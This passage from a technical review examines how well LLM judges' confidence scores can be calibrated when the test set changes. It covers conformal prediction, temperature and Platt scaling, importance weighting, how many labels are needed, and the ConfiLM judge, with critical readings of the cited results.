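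The widths of the intervals help explain the failures. For GPT-4o mini's consistency scores, an average width of 0.69 points was enough for 90% coverage within SummEval, but DialSumm needed 1.84. Intervals set on SummEval had an average width of only 0.54 points on DialSumm and usually missed the human scores. Intervals set on DialSumm were 1.84 points wide on SummEval, far wider than it needed, but still contained only 66.5% of the human scores, so they must often have been in the wrong place. The same pattern of judge probabilities corresponded to different human scores on the two sets, which is a conditional shift, and making the intervals somewhat wider wouldn't reliably fix it. Both sets contain summaries rated on the same qualities, so a move to an unfamiliar task could well be worse.

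*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) presents a conformal method for cases where the mix of tasks changes. It labels each answer "correct", "incorrect" or both, and returning both means the judge has effectively abstained. Weighted conformal prediction, an older method, weights each labelled example by how common its group is in the target set relative to the source set. If coding questions make up 20% of the source set and 60% of the target set, each labelled coding question gets a weight of 3.

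In practice, people have to estimate these shares from samples. Suppose the source share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 25% and the target share from 50% to 70%. The weight could then be anywhere from 2 to 4.7. Shihab and Afrin's method includes a label in its answer if any weight in the plausible range would include it. The guaranteed coverage is

1 − α − δ − τ − κ

where δ is the chance that the plausible ranges are wrong, τ measures changes in the mix of inputs within a group, and κ measures changes in how likely the same input is to be correct. Unlabelled data can't put an upper limit on τ or κ, so the guarantee is only as good as the assumption that both are small.

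They compared it with ordinary conformal prediction on 336 artificial changes of mix and 336 moves between real tasks, with a coverage target of 90%. A move counts as a failure if measured coverage was below that target.

| Test and method | Mean coverage | Failures | Mean number of labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial mix, ordinary method | 95.4% | 44 | 1.65 |
| Artificial mix, new method | 97.3% | 13 | 1.74 |
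| Real tasks, ordinary method | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
| Real tasks, new method | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |

The extra coverage mostly comes from abstaining more. The method returns an average of 1.87 of the 2 labels, so it gives a definite answer in only about 13% of cases. A rule that ignored the input and returned both labels 96.2% of the time and neither otherwise would have the same coverage, with an average of 1.92 labels. When Shihab and Afrin raised the ordinary method's target from 90% to 92.5%, it did almost as well as the new one on the artificial mixes, with 16 failures and the same average number of labels.

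They also prove that little more is possible without further assumptions. If the link between inputs and correctness can change in any way, a method that guarantees 90% coverage must return at least 1.8 labels on average. Labels from the target set can reveal when the assumptions fail. Audits with these labels detected a change in the share of correct answers within groups in 71 of the 336 moves between real tasks and in none of the artificial moves.

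## Can confidence be corrected for a new test set, and how many labels does it take?

A small number of labels from the new test set can partly correct a judge's confidence. In the main experiment, 16 labelled answers removed much of the judges' overconfidence, but the corrected confidences were still, on average, only slightly better than reporting 0.5 every time. Corrections taken from another task were riskier, and none of these methods makes the verdicts more accurate.

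### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Both methods replace a confidence c with a new one, c′, using a formula fitted on labelled verdicts. They work on the log-odds, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T:

c′ = σ(logit(c) / T), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by T = 3 gives 0.98, so c′ is 0.73. With the same T, a confidence of 0.80 becomes 0.61, and 0.50 stays at 0.50. Values of T above 1 reduce overconfidence, and values below 1 reduce underconfidence. The usual way to choose T is to minimise log loss, which is the average of −ln(c′) over right verdicts and −ln(1 − c′) over wrong ones.

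The temperature a judge needs depends on how overconfident it is. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small judge that was almost perfectly calibrated at T = 1.75, which lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.84. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) needed T = 20.1 for a judge that was barely better than chance. That temperature lowers 0.95 to 0.54.

Platt scaling has two numbers to fit:

c′ = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

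With a = 1/T and b = 0, Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling. The number b moves every confidence up or down. For example, with a = 1/3 and b = −0.5, 0.95 becomes 0.62 and 0.50 becomes 0.38. Unlike temperature scaling, Platt scaling can move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other.

With two possible outcomes, neither method changes how the verdicts rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. Higher confidence means higher log-odds, and dividing the log-odds by a positive T, or multiplying them by a positive a and adding b, keeps them in the same order. Applying σ does too. With three options, the result of temperature scaling also depends on how the rest of the probability is divided, so the order can change. At T = 3, the confidence of a verdict with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 drops from 0.60 to 0.42, while that of a verdict with 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01 drops only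 from 0.58 to 0.47.

The ten invented verdicts from the first section show how little a correction may achieve. Temperature scaling with T = 3 lowers their mean confidence from 0.76 to 0.605, which almost removes the overconfidence because their accuracy is 0.60. But AUROC stays at 0.75, the Brier score improves only from 0.232 to 0.222, and ECE rises from 0.20 to 0.21. The two verdicts with a confidence of 0.6 were both wrong, and no temperature can lower their confidence below 0.5.

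### A test across eight tasks

Afrin and Shihab tested whether such corrections carry over from one task to another. They used eight tasks with 40 questions each: school maths, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes/no question, dialogue summaries, Python programs and questions about common misconceptions. The judge read the question, a reference answer and a candidate model's answer, then scored the candidate's answer for correctness between 0 and 1.

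A transfer consists of one judge, one source task and one target task. The main set has 448 transfers, which pair each of eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters with 56 ordered pairs of tasks. Four more judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters add 224 transfers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56. Afrin and Shihab then repeated the main set with answers from a second candidate model, which added another 448 and brought the total to 1,176 transfers and 13 judges.

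They fitted each correction on 24 labelled answers from the source task, on 168 from the seven tasks other than the target, or on 16 from the target task. They tested each one on the other 24 answers from the target task. The table shows the average change in the Brier score (negative is better) and the share of transfers in which the correction worsened it.

| Correction | Labels from | Change in Brier score | Made worse | Change, second candidate | Made worse, second candidate |
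|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Source task | −0.147 | 13% | −0.143 | 8% |
| Temperature | Seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% | −0.152 | 9% |
| Temperature | Target task | −0.171 | 9% | −0.155 | 5% |
| Platt | Source task | −0.052 | 34% | −0.058 | 24% |
| Platt | Target task | −0.136 | 12% | −0.102 | 11% |

In Afrin and Shihab's results, target labels helped Platt scaling much more than temperature scaling. Fitting on the target instead of the source cut the share of transfers in which Platt scaling did harm from 34% to 12%. For temperature scaling the share fell only from 13% to 9%, and the 95% intervals for those two figures overlap almost completely (2% to 26% and 0% to 24%). Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between Platt scaling fitted on the source (34%) and temperature scaling fitted on the target (9%), but that comparison changes both the method and the labels.

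A likely reason is that b in Platt scaling reflects the share of correct answers on the source task. If a candidate gets nearly every source question wrong, the best fit assigns low confidence to every answer, which works badly on a task where the candidate does well. In 20% of the source fits, a was below 0.01, so the corrected confidence barely depended on what the judge had reported. Temperature scaling can't adjust to the share of correct answers. It can only make the judge's confidence more or less extreme, and most of these judges needed less extreme confidence on every task.

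Even the best correction was only slightly better than always reporting 0.5, which gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25. The average score before correction was 0.414. Subtracting the changes in the table gives 0.267 for temperature scaling fitted on the source, 0.251 for the pooled version and 0.243 for the version with target labels. The judges' AUROC averaged 0.611, so their confidence contained little information for any correction to work with.

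The results for stronger judges are more encouraging, but only with target labels. The four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on the source worsened it by 0.018 on average and in 55% of transfers, whereas the same method with 16 target labels improved it by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232, the source version worsened the score by 0.052 and the target version improved it by the same amount. A correction fitted on the source can do more harm when the judge's confidence is already fairly good. However, some of the gain from target labels may come only from learning how often the candidate is right. For example, if 80% of answers are correct, a constant confidence of 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.16.

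There is less evidence here than the number of transfers suggests. A correction fitted on the target is the same whatever the source, so its 448 results are 64 combinations of judge and task, each counted seven times. The 9% is 6 of those 64, and the 5% for the second candidate is 3 of 64. With only 24 test answers per combination, a different split could easily change the results for a few of them. Afrin and Shihab tried ten splits, and temperature scaling with target labels was the best method or tied for best in all ten, with harm in at most 16% of transfers.

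Other limits make it hard to apply the figures to today's judges. The candidate models had only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only frontier judge. All the judges stated their confidence as a number, without any reasoning. The prompt cut each candidate's answer to 300 characters, which may have removed the end of some maths solutions and programs. A small Qwen model assigned 65% of the correctness labels for the summaries. I trust the ranking of the methods more than the exact percentages.

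### Predicting which corrections will fail

Afrin and Shihab found that the accuracy gap between the source and target tasks only weakly predicted whether a borrowed correction would do harm. The correlation between this gap and the change in the Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second candidate's answers, it was 0.09.

Using the same labels to measure both the accuracy gap and the result would have given a correlation of 0.44. Chance errors in those labels would then affect both quantities and make them look more closely related than they are. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 target labels was a better warning sign. It predicted the error after correction with both candidates. But anyone who has those labels can also use them to fit a new correction.

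Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test for rejecting bad corrections. It uses their lower bound on calibration error, which is the change in accuracy minus both the change in mean confidence and any gap between accuracy and mean confidence on the source. The test computes this bound from the corrected confidences, subtracts a safety margin for sampling error, and rejects the correction if the remainder is above a chosen tolerance.

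The safety margin is the problem. It is 4εₛ + 2εₜ, where for each set

ε = √(ln(4(K + 1) / δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of labels, K is the number of corrections under test, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With K = 6 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.44 for 16 labels. The total margin is then about 2.7, so the test cannot reject any correction, because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. With 1,024 labels per set, ε is 0.056 and the margin is 0.33. Even then, the test rejects a correction at a tolerance of 0.10 only if the measured discrepancy is more than 0.43.

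In simulations based on the real judges' records, the test detected none of the bad corrections with up to 256 target labels, 2% with 512 and 13% with 1,024. It produced no false positives. Passing the test is therefore almost no evidence that a correction is good, and 16 labels are more useful for fitting a new temperature than 1,024 are for running this test.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting tries to correct confidence without any target labels. As in weighted conformal prediction, each labelled source example gets a weight for how common that kind of input is on the target relative to the source:

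w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)

In the covariate-shift example from the first section, the source was half general knowledge and half maths, and the target was only maths. The weights are therefore 0 for general knowledge and 2 for maths, and a correction fitted with them lowers the judge's confidence from 0.8 to 0.7, its accuracy on maths. Afrin and Shihab prove that the weighted source error equals the target error if the change is a pure covariate shift and every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source.

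In practice, one has to estimate the weights, which they did with the classifier from the first section that tells tasks apart by the wording of their questions. With equal numbers of source and target questions, a source question that the classifier gives a 75% chance of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

The classifier could separate the tasks almost perfectly, so no source question looked enough like a target question to be worth giving more weight. After the usual trimming and rescaling, the weights were nearly equal, and the median effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², was 23.9 out of 24. Weighted Platt scaling had the same average Brier score as the plain version, 0.362, and did harm equally often.

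The failure doesn't seem to come from a programming error. When Afrin and Shihab constructed a shift with enough overlap, weighting reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. When they reversed the link between confidence and correctness, weighting made no difference, as expected in theory. But the lack of overlap is in the words of the questions, and two tasks might have more in common under a better description of what makes an answer hard to judge.

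They also tried a correction for label shift, which uses the judge's confidences to estimate the share of correct answers in the target set without labels. It helped when they created a pure label shift, but on the real tasks it worsened the Brier score by 0.023 on average and did harm in 49% of transfers. No method can guarantee good calibration on unlabelled data without assumptions about the shift, and the assumptions behind both methods were evidently wrong here.

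A correction fitted on another dataset can still work if the judge errs in a similar way on both. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that Platt scaling occasionally did better when fitted on another dataset than on the target's own labels. This happened when the target's own bias was too weak to learn from and had the same direction on both datasets. The direction isn't always the same for judges. Qwen 32B's agreement across samples was too low on easy maths pairs, so a temperature that made it more cautious would have worsened its calibration there.

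### How many labels are enough?

If a judge is right about half the time, 16 labels measure its accuracy only to within about 25 percentage points either way. They were still enough for temperature scaling because it fits only one number and the judges were so overconfident that almost any temperature well above 1 helped. Correcting a judge whose confidence is only slightly off will probably take more labels.

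Isotonic regression is a flexible correction that fits a step function that never decreases as confidence rises, so it can correct a judge that is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) found that it often worked with as few as 50 labels, depending on how hard the dataset was. The paper studied models' confidence in their own maths answers, so the number may differ for judges. It also found that a correction could transfer well from one dataset to another but badly in the other direction.

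Labels from the right dataset can greatly improve confidence scores without adding much information about individual questions. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted their own chances of answering a question correctly. On a hard set of factual questions, isotonic regression cut the squared error of Qwen3-8B's predictions from 0.601 to 0.028. The model probably knew very few of the answers, and in that case a correction can achieve most of the gain by reporting low confidence every time.

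A few hundred labels seem to be enough to correct the scores that judges give. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) corrected scores from 1 to 5 by judges including GPT-5 and Kimi K3. Their preferred method matches the distribution of the judge's scores to that of human scores. For example, if 30% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower and 30% of human scores are 2 or lower, a judge's 3 becomes a 2. After 100 labels, the error was typically about 9% above the lowest that the same run reached, and after 200 it was 5% to 6% above. For methods fitted all at once, ten times as many labels reduced the error by only 4.3%.

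These labels came from the same datasets as the test answers, so the study doesn't show that a correction made for one task would work on another. Confidence on one dataset, BiGGen Bench, was hard to correct with any method or number of labels. BiGGen Bench has separate grading criteria for each question, and Subasic and colleagues suggest that one correction can't fit them all. An unfamiliar test set with many kinds of task could have the same problem.

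Checking a correction takes more labels than fitting one, and the labels must be new. With 100 new labels, one can estimate the gap between mean confidence and accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, and with 400, to within about 5. For a new test set, it might therefore be reasonable to use 50 labels to fit a temperature and a few hundred others to check it, which is still far fewer than the 4,000 labelled verdicts that Radharapu and colleagues used to train their hidden-state probes.

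Labels can also improve the verdicts themselves. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) describes small programs that grade search results. Showing the system 16 human labels per topic raised its agreement with people by 0.096 to 0.166 on the α scale, and more than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. LLM judges given the same labels also improved. If a judge is often wrong on unfamiliar material, it may be better to use the first few labels to improve its verdicts than to correct its confidence.

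### Better calibration doesn't always improve decisions

People often want calibrated confidence so that they can decide which verdicts to accept. Temperature and Platt scaling don't change how verdicts rank by confidence, so any cut-off on the corrected scale accepts the same verdicts as some cut-off on the original scale. These corrections can therefore help with the decision only if someone has fixed the cut-off in advance.

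Afrin and Shihab tested such a case with a rule that accepted an answer if its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, at a penalty of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks pushed many confidences below the cut-off, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. This happened even though Platt scaling improves the Brier score on average.

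The size of that rise is doubtful. If a wrong acceptance has a loss of 1, the average loss at 37% acceptance can't exceed 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37 = 0.685, even if every accepted answer is wrong. Either errors have a loss greater than 1 or the figure is wrong. The experiment also provides no evidence about temperature scaling, the method with the better results, because temperature scaling never moves a confidence across 0.5 and so wouldn't have changed any decisions.

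Nandakishore also found that a judge could be well calibrated without being very useful. The judge, CLM, picks an answer by comparing numerical representations of texts and doesn't write a verdict. It was right on 47.5% to 59.3% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. A single temperature, fitted on held-out labels from all six benchmarks together, reduced its ECE from between 0.235 and 0.402 to at most 0.062. On JudgeBench, this gave a lower ECE than a temperature fitted on JudgeBench alone (0.062 against 0.083). CLM's confidence now better reflected that it was close to guessing, but it still didn't save much work. When Nandakishore combined it with a stronger judge and required the combination to keep 97% of the stronger judge's accuracy, CLM had to hand 92% to 100% of cases to the stronger judge.

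If the only aim is to decide which verdicts to accept, one can use labels from the new test set to choose a new confidence cut-off directly. Jung and colleagues' procedure does this and doesn't require calibrated confidence.

### ConfiLM: giving the judge the candidates' confidence

Xie and colleagues took a different approach with ConfiLM, the judge for which they wrote Olympic 2024. It is based on the idea that a candidate model may be less confident when it makes something up. In the rugby example from the first section, response confidence was 0.865 for the accurate report and 0.715 for the one with the wrong date. Unlike GPT-4o, ConfiLM chose the accurate report.

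ConfiLM is a version of Llama-3-8B trained on 694 human-labelled pairs of answers to everyday instructions. Its prompt describes each answer's confidence in words, such as "Clearly confident" for values between 0.7 and 0.8. For comparison, Xie and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on the same pairs without these descriptions. The table shows F1 scores on Olympic 2024.

| Judge | Overall | Writing | Role-play | Maths | Reasoning | Extraction |
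|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no extra training | 0.536 | 0.267 | 0.650 | 0.693 | 0.635 | 0.388 |
| Trained without confidence | 0.582 | 0.603 | 0.573 | 0.333 | 0.628 | 0.458 |
| ConfiLM | 0.621 | 0.723 | 0.566 | 0.510 | 0.670 | 0.594 |

ConfiLM scored 0.039 higher than the version trained without confidence and had the highest writing score of the 12 judges in the study. But it did worse than the untrained model in maths and role-play, and GPT-4o scored higher overall, at 0.678.

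The advantage of 0.039 is small for a test set of 220 pairs. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the advantage amounts to about nine pairs. If exactly one of the two trained judges were right on 20% of the pairs, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 0.06, larger than the difference itself. The true margin is probably wider because many pairs share an instruction.

Xie and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the best F1 on Olympic 2024. This tends to inflate the scores of both trained judges, and the set is no longer an independent test of either. The format of the confidences also mattered a great deal. When they gave ConfiLM the confidences as numbers instead of words, its F1 was 0.505, lower than without any confidence information.

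A second experiment repeated the comparison with 600 training pairs and kept the other 94 as a test on familiar data. On those 94 pairs, ConfiLM scored 0.581 and the version without confidence 0.585, so there was no gain. On Olympic 2024 the scores were 0.577 and 0.535, a gain of 0.042. This is similar to the gain in the first experiment, which is some reassurance, but both experiments used the same test questions. Removing 94 training pairs also lowered ConfiLM's score by 0.044, more than the original gain from the confidence information. The untrained model's score also differs between the two experiments (0.536 and 0.519), although nothing about that model should have changed.

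The guidelines for the human annotators listed the confidence of each response as a factor to consider, along with its correctness, logic and vividness. If "confidence" meant the number later given to the judge, and not just the tone of the answer, some of ConfiLM's advantage would come from how the labels were made.

Adding the confidence descriptions to the prompts of judges without special training didn't reliably improve them. Two of the six general-purpose judges improved on Olympic 2024 and four got worse, including GPT-4o, which fell from 0.678 to 0.653. The method also requires token probabilities from every candidate model, which aren't always available.

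ConfiLM doesn't correct the judge's own confidence. Its mean evaluation confidence on Olympic 2024 was 0.982, far above its F1 of 0.621 and almost the same as the 0.979 of the version trained without confidence.
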